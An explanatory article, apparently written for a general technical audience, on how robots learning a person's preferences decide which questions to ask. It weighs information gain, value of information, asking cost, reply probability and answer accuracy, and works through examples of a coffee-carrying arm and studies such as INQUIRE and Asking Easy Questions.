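# Asking people to teach robots: the cost of questions, the chance of a reply and the reliability of the answers

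## What a robot asks of its teacher, and when asking is worth it

In interactive robot learning, people teach a robot how they want a task done by demonstrating the task, correcting the robot or answering its questions. Researchers took up this approach largely because designers struggle to write down in advance everything a particular person cares about. A robot can fill some of the gaps by asking, but each question takes up the person's time, and the person may ignore it or answer it wrongly.

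When a household robot carries coffee to its owner, the shortest route across the table may pass close to her open laptop. Some owners would not mind, while others would much rather wait for their coffee than risk the laptop. The robot has to find out which sort of owner it has, or guess. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same scene. A robot arm brings a mug of coffee down to a table beside a seated person, who can push the arm when she dislikes what it is doing. Experiments in the field still use cups and laptops in 2026.

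### Five kinds of request

A query is a robot's request for teaching, together with the replies it allows. Its form is called its interaction type. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) defines demonstrations, corrections, preference comparisons and binary judgements by what the robot presents and what the person can choose in reply. Requests for help, common in work on mobile robots, are a fifth type.

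| Interaction type | What the robot presents | What the person does | With the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A starting position | Produces a whole movement | She guides the arm from the counter to her desk |
| Correction | One movement | Changes the part she dislikes | She pushes the arm away from the laptop |
| Preference comparison | Two movements | Picks the better one | She watches two routes on a screen and taps one |
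| Binary judgement | One movement | Approves or rejects it | She gives the short route a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Request for help | Something the robot cannot perceive or do | Supplies a fact or lends a hand | She tells the robot whether the cup has a lid |

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, counted the possible replies to different kinds of request. A demonstrator with four controls and twenty time steps can give 4²⁰ different demonstrations, about a trillion, while a person comparing two movements has two possible answers. They expected mental effort to rise with the size of the reply and the number of choices, but their study of 144 people, who either landed a simulated spacecraft or captioned images, did not support this. Giving demonstrations and giving thumbs-up judgements were the least mentally demanding, and picking out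 the part of an example that was best, or that best justified a caption, was the most demanding. A person with a movement in mind presumably just makes it, without considering the alternatives. But these demonstrators were typing or pressing keys, and nobody had to move a robot arm by hand.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared twelve people who answered preference comparisons with twelve others who had guided a real robot arm by hand. On the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the guiding. Overall workload averaged 17.4 and 24.2, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of that size. It is still unclear whether comparisons also take less mental effort. Workload depends on the equipment too. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024), 24 people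 made the same drawing by guiding a robot arm and by moving a virtual marker, and they reported significantly more workload with the arm. Both methods are demonstrations, so workload can differ even within one type of interaction.

### How an answer changes the robot's belief

What the robot is trying to learn is a reward function, a numerical score over behaviours that stands for what the person wants. Most of this work builds the score from features, which are measurable properties of a behaviour, and multiplies each feature by a weight. For the coffee, two features will do:

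reward = 10 × (coffee arrives promptly) + w × (arm passes close to the laptop)

The short route scores 1 on both features, and waiting until the owner moves the laptop scores 0 on both. If she does not mind, w is 0 and the short route is worth +10. If she does mind, w is −20 and it is worth −10. The robot's belief is a probability distribution over the possible reward functions, here 60% on w = 0 and 40% on w = −20. All the figures for the coffee decision are illustrative.

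Experimental systems have more to keep track of. In the coffee task that Merker and colleagues simulated, the features that mattered were distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and how upright the cup stayed. The robot also had to learn that an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen were irrelevant. If the owner cares about something not on the list, such as motor noise while she is on a call, no choice of weights can express it. Researchers call this mismatch between the robot's assumptions and the truth misspecification. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that a robot should not force a person's input into its known features when the input fits none of them.

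To learn from an answer, the robot needs a model of how people answer. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, which assumes that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The rationality parameter β indicates how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows, her error rate approaches zero, and in the limit each answer rules out every reward function that disagrees with it. Suppose the robot asks the owner to choose between the short route and waiting, which differ by 10 in reward whichever kind of owner she is. With β = 0.22 she gives the correct answer 90% of the time. If the robot instead showed her two routes that differed by only 1, she would pick the better one 55% of the time with the same β. Her accuracy therefore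 depends partly on how close the options are in reward.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann model for a person who settles for good enough. If the robot assumes only that her choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best available, the Boltzmann model is the distribution that adds the least to that assumption. A wider margin means a lower β. This makes the model a reasonable default, but it doesn't guarantee that actual owners err in this way.

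The robot then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies its old belief in each reward function by the probability of the answer under that function, then rescales the products to sum to 1. If the owner, whose answers are 90% accurate, says she does not mind, the products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the robot's belief that she does not mind rises from 60% to 93%. If she says she does mind, that belief falls to 14%.

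The same method works for the other interaction types, because Jeon and colleagues treat each as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set is the two movements on the screen. In a demonstration, it is every movement the teacher could have made, which is why one demonstration can rule out far more reward functions than one comparison. But the robot isn't shown that larger set, so it has to assume what she could have done, and a wrong assumption leads to a wrong inference.

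Corrections can also be ambiguous. When the owner pushes the arm further from the laptop, the robot raises the weight on laptop distance, as in a worked example in *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023). But *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that the same push also moves the arm relative to the table edge, lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture. Any of these might have been her reason for pushing. Losey and colleagues update only the feature that best matches the push, assuming that people usually mean to correct one thing at a time.

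Information gain measures how much a robot can expect to learn from an answer. It is the expected fall in entropy, which measures the robot's uncertainty in bits, as −Σ p log₂ p over the possibilities. Entropy is 0 when the robot is certain, 1 bit when it is evenly split between two possibilities, and 0.97 bits for the 60–40 belief about the laptop. An owner who is always right would supply all 0.97 bits, the 90%-accurate owner supplies 0.51, and an owner who is right 60% of the time supplies 0.03. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) notes that a comparison of two options can never yield more than 1 bit, however well the robot chooses them.

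### Cost, response and accuracy

Bits alone do not settle whether to ask. For that the robot needs three numbers about the person.

The asking cost, c, is the time, effort and interruption that a query demands of the teacher, measured on the same scale as the outcomes of the robot's decision. If a prompt coffee is worth 10 and c is 1, the robot counts each question as a loss of a tenth of that coffee's value. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the cost might reflect how long an answer takes, how many similar questions the teacher has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. Losey and colleagues include the teacher's effort in the reward function, as a penalty that grows with the square of the force she applies to the robot's arm.

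The response probability, ρ, is the chance that the teacher replies at all. The answer accuracy, η, is the chance that a reply is correct. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) treats the two separately in a planning model for robots that ask office workers for help, and calls ρ "availability".

A person's chance of replying, ρ, is separate from the reliability of her answers, η, though the two are easy to confuse because people who are eager to help seem likely to be good at it. An owner on the phone may wave the robot on without looking up, so her ρ is high and her η is poor. Another owner may know exactly how she feels about coffee near her laptop but be out in the garden when the robot asks. Even a willing and attentive person may answer with the wrong feature in mind. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its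 own β, which drops to zero for a feature the person did not attend to. If she compared two routes by how level the cup stayed, the robot learns nothing about the laptop from her reply, however prompt and sincere it is.

### Whether to ask about the laptop

The robot is 60% sure that the owner does not mind. Going at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and waiting is worth 0, so if the robot doesn't ask, it should go.

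Now suppose that it asks, she replies, and it does as she says. If she does not mind, a correct reply sends it down the short route for +10 and a wrong one leaves it waiting for 0. If she does mind, a correct reply makes it wait, and a wrong one sends it past the laptop for −10. Following her answer is therefore worth

0.6 × 10η − 0.4 × 10(1 − η) = 10η − 4

which is 5 at η = 0.9, or 3 more than going at once.

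She may not reply, however. Assume that the robot pays c whenever it asks, and that silence costs nothing further and carries no information. Silence then leaves it where it began, with a short route worth 2. Asking is worth ρ(10η − 4) + (1 − ρ) × 2 − c altogether, which beats going at once when

ρ(10η − 6) > c

At ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.9 the left side is 1.5, so the robot should ask when the cost of interrupting is below 1.5. At η = 0.6 the left side is zero for every ρ, so asking has no benefit even when interrupting has no cost.

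The question is worth zero, even though an owner with 60% accuracy still supplies 0.03 bits, because neither reply can improve on the decision the robot would have made alone. If she says that she minds, the robot's belief moves only to even odds, where going and waiting are both worth 0. If she says that she does not mind, it goes, as it would have done anyway. Judging the question by bits would therefore overstate its value in coffees and laptops.

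The calculation also shows that merging ρ and η into a single "chance of a correct reply" can hide a large difference in the value of a question. An owner who always answers and is right 60% of the time has the same 60% chance of giving a correct reply as an owner who answers 60% of the time and is always right. But a question to the first owner is worth nothing, while a question to the second is worth up to 2.4, because a wrong answer can overrule the robot's own judgement and silence can't.

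The term 10η − 6 is ten times the gap between the owner's accuracy and the robot's confidence of 0.6. With these stakes, a question is worth something only if the owner's accuracy is higher than the robot's confidence. If the robot were already 90% sure that she did not mind, her 90%-accurate answer would add nothing, because going at once and following her answer would both be worth 8. If the stakes were unequal, with passing the laptop of an owner who minds worth −50, the robot at 60% confidence would wait by default, and a reply from the same owner would be worth 3.4 before the cost of asking.

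None of this explains where c, ρ and η come from, or which of them a designer should try to improve. Researchers take four views on this. Some think the robot should get the most information for the effort, comparing queries of every type by their expected bits and their burden on the person, as the INQUIRE system that Callaghan describes can do. Others focus on the reliability of the answers, η, and would have the robot ask questions that people can answer well, with options that differ clearly and noticeably. Those who work on robots among busy people focus on the chance of a reply, ρ, and plan around who is likely to respond. A fourth group thinks the person should choose the timing. They prefer human-gated teaching, in which the person steps in when she sees a reason to, over robot-gated teaching, in which the robot decides when teaching takes place.

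## Choosing the question that gives most information for its cost

A robot that can ask for demonstrations, corrections, comparisons or thumbs-up judgements needs a way to choose among them. Any way of choosing makes an assumption about the person's effort, and leaving effort out of the calculation assumes that every query takes the same amount. In practice this favours demonstrations. Callaghan simulated robots that picked the type of each query by information gain alone while they learned how a teacher likes the toppings arranged on a pizza. Two of the three versions asked mostly for demonstrations, and the third usually began with them before turning to comparisons. In eight of the nine pairings of teacher and learner, robots that could ask only for demonstrations earned at least as much reward as robots that were free to choose. Callaghan argued that designers have to take effort and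 frustration into account, and did not conclude that robots should only ever ask for demonstrations.

There is good reason to state openly how much weight the robot gives to interrupting someone. A designer or an owner can then change that weight. The robot also has a reason to stop asking, because at some point it will learn too little from another answer to justify the interruption.

### How INQUIRE compares unlike questions

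*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses a query's type and content together. From its current position, the robot samples a set of possible movements by taking random actions. It also keeps a set of candidate reward functions, whose spread represents its uncertainty. For each interaction type, it lists every query it could pose (the query space) and every reply the teacher could give (the choice space). A demonstration has only one possible query, because the robot just hands over control, while a comparison can use any pair of sampled movements.

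A robot can compare what it would learn from a push on its arm and from a tap on a screen only if both replies are in a common form. INQUIRE converts every reply into a set of accepted movements and a set of rejected ones.

| Reply | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The movement the owner showed | Every other sampled movement |
| Correction | The corrected movement | The robot's original movement |
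| Preference comparison | The movement she picked | The other movement |
| Thumbs-up | The robot's movement | Every other sampled movement |
| Thumbs-down | Every other sampled movement | The robot's movement |

The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of each reply under each candidate reward function:

P(reply) = sum of exp(β × reward) over the accepted movements ÷ the same sum over the accepted and rejected movements together

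Fitzgerald and colleagues used β = 20 for every type. To find the information gain of a query, the robot compares the probability of each reply under one candidate with its average probability over all M candidates:

gain = (1 ÷ M) × the sum, over all replies and candidates, of P(reply) × log₂(P(reply) ÷ average P(reply))

If every candidate gives a reply the same probability, the logarithm is zero and the robot learns nothing from that reply. The gain is large when the candidates predict different responses from the teacher. The robot finds the most informative query of each type, divides its gain by the logarithm of that type's cost, and asks the query with the highest score. After the reply, it adjusts all its candidates so that they give a higher probability to the replies received so far.

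Suppose the coffee robot assigns equal probability to its owner favouring the short route, a wide detour, a slow approach or waiting, and she never makes a mistake. A demonstration would show which of the four she favours, which gives 2 bits of information. A comparison that splits the four possibilities evenly gives 1 bit. If she approves only her favourite, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the short route gives 0.81 bits on average, because three times out of four she will reject it and leave three possibilities open. If all three questions cost the same, the robot should ask for the demonstration.

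The conversion into accepted and rejected movements is rough in places. Taken literally, it assumes that an owner who gives a thumbs-up prefers the robot's movement to every alternative, when she may only find it acceptable. Fitzgerald and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the movement with the average alternative. Corrections are a bigger problem, because the published formula compares each possible correction only with the robot's original movement, so the probabilities of all the possible corrections need not add up to 1. The result is not strictly an information gain, and it is doubtful whether the robot can fairly rank it against the gains of the other types. Callaghan's pizza experiments used a version in which the probabilities do add up to 1.

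### What the robot asked for, and who was answering

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE in four simulated domains. In the simplest, the robot estimated eight hidden weights directly. In another, it learned eight weights for controlling a moving system. In the other two, landing a spacecraft and placing pizza toppings, it learned four weights each. The robot asked 20 questions per run, either from a new starting position each time or from the same one throughout. They compared INQUIRE with DemPref, which always collects three demonstrations and then switches to comparisons, and with robots limited to a single interaction type.

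When all queries cost the same, INQUIRE chose corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions of the weight-estimation task, where demonstrations were unavailable, and comparisons after that. In the other three domains it chose one demonstration, then comparisons, with an occasional further demonstration in the spacecraft task. Averaged over the domains, it came closest to the true weights and earned the most reward. Its lead was clearest when the starting position never changed. Once a teacher has shown the best movement from one position, further demonstrations will be much the same, so a robot limited to demonstrations learns little after the first.

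The researchers then gave a demonstration a cost of 20, a correction 15, a comparison 10 and a binary judgement 5. INQUIRE now asked many more binary questions, early in the moving-system task, midway through weight estimation, and at intervals throughout the spacecraft task. On average it also reduced its error at a lower total cost than its competitors. However, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes binary ratings as quick and easy to give but so coarse that a robot needs more of them. If each interruption annoys the owner however short it is, a cost based on answering time will be too low for these questions.

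The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward and never made a mistake. It gave a thumbs-up when a movement scored at or above the 75th percentile of the movements it had sampled. The lack of mistakes probably makes binary questions in particular look better than they would with a human teacher. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a person who gives the wrong thumbs-up or thumbs-down tells the robot the opposite of what she means, whereas a clumsy demonstration may still be good enough to learn from. They suggest a separate β for each interaction type. In a later study that did not test costs, Callaghan had eleven people teach a simulated robot that chose its queries by information gain alone. The robot learned their pizza preferences consistently, but in the spacecraft task one of the two versions seemed to get worse as teaching went on.

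Fitzgerald and colleagues offer the costs themselves only as an example, and expect the right figures to differ from one domain to the next.

### Why the choice depends on the unit

INQUIRE's rule would still be flawed with better cost figures, because it divides information by the logarithm of the cost. A demonstration that costs four times as much as a binary question needs only ln 20 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.86, times as much information to be chosen. Perhaps the logarithm was meant to give expensive queries a chance of being chosen, but its effect depends on the unit of cost. Converting the costs from minutes to seconds would multiply them all by 60 and change this ratio, even though the person's effort would be the same. The table shows how much information each type of query would need, as a multiple of the information from a binary question. These figures are a check on the rule and do not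 come from the paper.

| Interaction type | Cost | Dividing by log(cost) | Dividing by log(60 × cost) | Dividing by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary judgement | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference comparison | 10 | 1.43 | 1.12 | 2 |
| Correction | 15 | 1.68 | 1.19 | 3 |
| Demonstration | 20 | 1.86 | 1.24 | 4 |

Measuring time in seconds instead of minutes can change which question the robot asks. In the example with four possible favourites, the comparison gives 1.23 times as much information as the thumbs-up question. If the owner has no hands free for a demonstration or a correction, the robot will ask for a thumbs-up when it measures time in minutes, but will show her two routes to compare when it measures time in seconds.

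Costs of 1 or less cause worse problems. A cost of 1 has a logarithm of zero, so the score is undefined. Below 1 the logarithm is negative, and a more informative query gets a lower score than a less informative one at the same cost. A designer can choose a scale that avoids these cases and tune the costs until the robot behaves sensibly, but the costs then no longer measure anyone's effort.

Dividing by the cost itself removes the problem, since the last column of the table is the same in any unit. The robot would then maximise bits per minute. In the coffee example it would ask for the thumbs-up, because the demonstration gives only about 2.5 times as much information but takes four times as long.

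### Subtracting the cost, and when to stop

A ratio can rank questions, but it cannot tell the robot when to stop asking, because the best remaining question always has some score, however little it would teach. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, subtract the cost instead:

net value = information gain − cost

The designer now has to express the cost in bits by deciding how many bits a second of the owner's time is worth. This choice can change which question is best. Suppose a comparison takes 10 seconds and yields 0.5 bits, while a demonstration takes 60 seconds and yields 2 bits. If a second is worth 0.01 bits, the demonstration has the higher net value, 1.4 bits against 0.4. If a second is worth 0.04 bits, the comparison has the higher net value, 0.1 bits against −0.4.

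Bıyık and colleagues also state a theorem that the robot should stop asking if and only if the best available question has a negative net value. The "only if" half is simple, because asking a question with a net value of zero or more does no harm on average. The "if" half requires showing that a series of questions can't be worth asking when no single question is.

The proof adds up what the robot would learn from the answers to any list of further questions. Because answers overlap, the robot learns no more, on average, from a question late in the list than it would by asking that question now. Each question therefore adds at most the net value of the best question the robot could ask now. A list of five questions is worth at most five times that value, and if that value is negative, so is the value of the list.

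This reasoning holds for a list of questions that the robot fixes in advance. The proof does not cover a robot that chooses its second question after it gets the first answer, as a real robot can. A question that is poor on average may be excellent after a particular answer.

Suppose the owner cares about either the coffee's route or its timing, with equal probability. The robot has three questions about the route and three about the timing, each with sixteen possible answers. If she cares about the route, her answers to the route questions are independent, with all sixteen equally likely, and she gives a fixed default answer to every timing question. If she cares about timing, the reverse holds. The robot can also ask her directly which she cares about. She never makes a mistake, and every question costs 3 bits.

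Asking which topic matters yields 1 bit. Starting with a question about the route or the timing yields about 2.83 bits, because more than half the time the robot will hear the default answer. None of these questions covers its cost of 3, so the theorem implies that the robot should not ask anything. However, the robot can gain by first asking which topic matters and then asking the three questions on that topic, which yield 4 bits each. This gives 13 bits in total for a cost of 12, a net value of +1. If the robot had committed in advance to the topic question and the three route questions, the route questions would have been wasted half the time, and it would have expected only 7 bits for the same cost. The proof is correct for a fixed list like this, but the robot should still ask, because it can choose its later questions after learning which topic matters.

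The example is artificial, and it is unclear how often a real robot would lose much by following the theorem. But household preferences sometimes depend on each other this way. An owner who never works at the table has no views on how close the arm should come to her laptop there, so it makes sense to ask first where she works.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on simulated users in four environments. They used a cost that was lower for comparisons in which one feature differs much more than the others, because people may find such comparisons easier to interpret. The robot stopped asking questions close to the best moment in all four environments. This was an easy test, however, because the researchers had tuned the cost on 100 other simulated users so that questions would stop being worth their cost at about the point where learning levelled off. In their studies with people, every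 participant answered a set number of questions, so those studies did not test whether the rule would stop at a point that a real owner finds reasonable.

### Information that would change the decision

Both of these methods treat every bit as equally useful. In the previous section's example, an answer from an owner with 60% accuracy carried some information but was worthless for the decision about the laptop. The gap between information and usefulness can be larger when the owner is accurate. Suppose w, the weight on passing close to the laptop, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 0. The short route is worth 10 + w, or −10 on average, so a robot that asks nothing should wait.

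Asking whether w is above or below −20 gives the most information, one full bit, because it splits the range in half. But if the answer is "above", w averages −10 and the short route is worth exactly 0, the same as waiting, so the question does not improve the expected outcome. Asking whether w is above −10 yields only 0.81 bits, but it adds 1.25 to the expected outcome, because one time in four the answer is "yes" and the short route is then worth 5 on average.

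Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. For a yes-or-no question it is

value = P(yes) × best expected outcome after "yes" + P(no) × best expected outcome after "no" − best expected outcome without asking

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used value of information to choose questions for pregnant women who were deciding about prenatal tests. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage, and the right choice depends on how a woman feels about each of more than 70 possible outcomes. Asking about all of them would take hours. The program starts from a distribution of other people's preferences and repeatedly asks the question with the highest value of information. A typical question is whether she would prefer a given outcome for certain or a gamble between the best outcome and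 the worst. The program stops when the expected loss from following its current recommendation instead of the best choice for that woman falls below a set threshold. Chajewska and colleagues prove that if her feelings about different outcomes are statistically independent, the most valuable question about any outcome lies at a point where two courses of action are equally good. In the coffee example, that point is w = −10.

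This approach can miss questions whose answers are valuable only together. Suppose the short route is worth 10 if the cup has a lid and the owner has saved her work, and −12 if either condition fails. Each condition holds half the time, independently, and the robot waits by default, which is worth 0. If it learns only that one condition holds, the short route is still worth −1 on average, so it would wait anyway. Neither answer has any value alone, and a robot that looks only one question ahead will ask neither. But if it asks about the lid and then, when there is one, asks about her work, it will find both conditions met a quarter of the time, which gives an expected value of 2.5. If each question costs 1, the expected cost is 1.5 and the net value is +1.

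Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, made this objection to one-step methods and proposed planning the whole conversation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a series of choices made while some facts are hidden, in this case what the user wants. At each step the system either asks a question, incurs its cost and updates its belief, or makes a final decision and ends the process. The value of a question then includes the value of everything the system might ask next. This is hard to compute because there are infinitely many possible preferences and, for gambles, infinitely many possible questions, so Boutilier had to approximate the solution.

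Not all methods look beyond the next question. *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts a fixed communication cost from the value of each question, and the agent stops asking when no single question has a positive net value. This rule fails in the lid example.

Looking only one step ahead works better with information gain than with value of information. The answers to a fixed list of questions overlap, so if the list is worth asking, at least one question in it is worth asking on its own. In the lid example, each condition provides a full bit, so a robot that seeks information gain would ask about both. The robot also doesn't need to know what it will use the answer for. An owner's feelings about coffee near her laptop will matter tomorrow, on a different table and perhaps with soup, but the value of information for this morning's delivery doesn't include those later uses.

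When the task is known, recent results favour choosing questions by their value of information. The 2026 paper *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* introduces REVOIR, a method for AI assistants to decide whether to ask a clarifying question.

In tests on ambiguous questions and on planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR asked fewer questions and succeeded more often than a method based on information gain. On the household tasks, it satisfied 13 to 15% more preferences than an assistant trained specifically to ask for clarification, while asking a fifth as many questions. It also asked fewer questions when users could easily correct a mistake.

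An answer's value for later tasks is harder to estimate. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studies web agents that decide which of a user's preferences to learn for future tasks. Including a cost for asking stopped the agents from asking too much. But a learned forecast of each user's future tasks did no measurably better than assuming that all kinds of task were equally likely, though better forecasts might still help, according to the paper.

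A robot that has a list of upcoming jobs does not need such a forecast. Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, treat lessons like warehouses, which are expensive to open but can serve many customers. If carrying one coffee herself costs the owner 5 and teaching the robot costs 20, she should carry the coffee when there are three deliveries and teach the robot when there are ten, assuming that the lesson works and the robot's time is free. The planner also estimates the chance that a lesson will work, and hands a task back to the person if teaching keeps failing. Compared with the best alternative, it lowered the total cost by 12 to 20% in simulation and by 23% on a physical conveyor. The researchers set the costs of teaching, helping and stating a preference beforehand, so these savings are in units they chose.

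### Where the costs could come from

*Beyond Labels*, published in 2026, comes closer to measuring the effort a question takes. Its experiments timed people recruited online as they judged the sentiment of words, with usable data from 83 people who picked one word from a set and 63 who ranked a set. Response times rose roughly linearly with the number of words. The learning algorithm can use this relationship to estimate how long each question will take and choose the one that gives the most information per second. The choice is the same whatever units are used.

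The way response time grows with the number of options affects what the algorithm should ask. If a person needs 2 seconds plus 1 second per option, and always chooses correctly among equally likely options, a question with two options yields 0.25 bits per second, one with four yields 0.33, and one with sixteen yields 0.22. These timings are made up, but whenever response time rises in a straight line with the number of options, adding more options eventually lowers the bits per second. The fitted lines describe average response times, and individual responses varied considerably. A robot would still have to learn how long its own owner takes, and whether she minds a ten-second question more during a call than over breakfast.

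Her time also has other uses. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents with several tasks that all depend on one person. If an agent searches for a missing fact itself, the person's attention stays available for another task, and if it asks, it can do other work while it waits. The cost of asking about the laptop would then depend on what else the robot needs to ask that morning, which a fixed cost for each type of query doesn't reflect.

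## Choosing questions that people can answer well

A question that takes two seconds to answer still wastes the robot owner's time if she can only guess the answer. Researchers who start from η, the reliability of the answers, try to avoid such questions.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that reaches for plates and has to learn how fast its user wants it to move. The robot starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 m/s as equally likely. If the user never made mistakes, asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s would halve the range and give the robot one full bit of information. But a real person can't see the difference between those speeds, so her answer would be nearly random.

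A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s splits the range at the same point as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, but she can easily tell 2.5 and 7.5 apart. Suppose her reward falls by one unit for every metre per second between the robot's speed and her preferred speed, and she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Her answer then provides about 0.74 bits of information when the choice is between 2.5 and 7.5, and about 0.007 bits when it is between 4.9 and 5.1.

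### Why volume removal favours identical options

The 4.9 or 5.1 question comes from volume removal, a rule for choosing comparisons that was popular when Bıyık and colleagues wrote their paper. When the robot uses Bayes' rule to update on an answer, the total weight on its candidate reward functions falls below 1 until it rescales the weights. Under volume removal, the robot asks the question with the largest expected fall.

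Write p for the probability that the robot assigns to an answer, averaged over its belief. If the person gives that answer, the remaining weight is p and the fall is 1 − p. The expected fall is therefore

volume removed = sum of p × (1 − p) over the answers = 1 − sum of p²

With K options, the K values of p add up to 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then K × (1/K)² = 1/K. No question can score more than 1 − 1/K. Now suppose the robot shows the same movement K times. The person has no reason to favour any copy, so she picks each with probability 1/K whatever her reward function is, and the question scores exactly 1 − 1/K. A set of identical options is therefore a global optimum of the rule, although the answer cannot teach the robot anything. (The published proof squares the probabilities before averaging them over the reward functions, which doesn't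 match the rule itself, but it reaches the same bound and the same conclusion.)

The coffee robot, 60% sure that its owner does not mind, would make this mistake. If it asks her to choose between the short route and waiting, and her answers are 90% accurate, it expects to hear "short route" 58% of the time, and the question scores 1 − 0.58² − 0.42² = 0.49. A question that offers the short route as both options scores 0.50, so the robot would choose it. Either answer to that question halves both weights, from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.2. This removes half the volume, but rescaling returns the weights to 60% and 40%, so the robot has learned nothing.

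Robots that used volume removal did learn in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the highest-scoring question. They say the computer's search usually stopped at another question that scored well compared with similar ones, and that such a question could be informative.

### The robot's uncertainty and the person's

Information gain does not have this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues show why by rewriting it as a difference between two entropies:

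information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty about the answer

A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. The robot's uncertainty is the entropy of its prediction of the answer. The person's uncertainty is the entropy that would remain if the robot knew her reward function, averaged over the robot's belief about that function.

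The table works through three questions for a robot that considers two reward functions equally likely. The probabilities are invented.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-identical routes, which either kind of owner would choose between 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Short route or waiting, which the two kinds of owner answer 95/5 in opposite directions | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.5 |
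| Spilling the coffee or not, which both kinds of owner answer 95/5 in the same direction | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits | 0.1 |

Volume removal cannot distinguish the useless question about near-identical routes from the useful one about waiting, because it ignores the person's uncertainty. With two options, it ranks questions exactly as the robot's uncertainty alone would, since both measures are highest when the robot predicts that the two answers are equally likely. The question about spilling is easy for everyone to answer, but the robot can already predict the answer.

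A robot that maximises information gain therefore needs no separate term for ease, and information gain is no harder to calculate than volume removal. Researchers who want the most information and those who want easy questions thus recommend the same formula, but it accounts for only one source of difficulty, a small difference in reward between the options. A question can also be hard because the owner has to watch a long video or imagine a situation she has never been in.

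### Letting people answer "About Equal"

Even a well-chosen comparison will sometimes show the owner two routes that she likes equally. If she has to pick one, the robot treats a coin toss as a preference. Bıyık and colleagues give her a third possible answer, "About Equal", and add a threshold δ to the choice model for the smallest difference that she can perceive. With β set to 1 and rewards R₁ and R₂ for the two options,

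P(picks option 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁))

P("About Equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(picks option 1) × P(picks option 2)

At δ = 0, the person never answers "About Equal", and the model is the ordinary Boltzmann one. For larger values, δ is the difference in reward at which she names the better option half the time. The simulations use δ = 1. At that value, she says "About Equal" 46% of the time when the two options are equally good and 38% of the time when their rewards differ by 1. In the second case, she picks the worse option 12% of the time, compared with 27% at δ = 0.

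The robot can also learn from the third answer, "About Equal". Suppose it shows its owner two equally long routes, one of them close to the laptop. If she does not mind the robot going near the laptop, the routes are worth the same to her. If she does mind, the closer one is worth 3 less. An answer of "About Equal" raises the robot's belief that she does not mind from 60% to 87%. In three of the four simulated environments, robots that used these answers learned faster than robots that discarded them. In the fourth, using them made very little difference.

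Bıyık and colleagues found that "About Equal" improved volume removal too, because a pair of identical options was no longer the highest-scoring question. Whether such a pair scores highest depends on δ, however. By the formulas above, at δ = 0.69 a person who sees two identical options gives each of the three answers a third of the time, so the pair again gets the highest score possible under volume removal.

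In all four environments, robots that used information gain learned faster than robots that used volume removal, with or without the third answer. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to the information-gain questions, especially the early ones. But information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing questions at random.

### How people rated the questions

Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people to teach a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people to teach a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Participants first ranked the features, which the researchers had described in plain language to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 comparisons in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one. After each comparison, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it had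 been to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier than the volume-removal questions in all three settings (p < 0.005). In both simulations, the volume-removal questions also included significantly more pairs that participants could not tell apart. At the end of the simulated tasks, each person compared two movements, each optimised for the reward function learned through one of the two rules, and people significantly preferred the information-gain version (p < 0.05). The researchers omitted this comparison for the Fetch because the optimisation would have taken too long.

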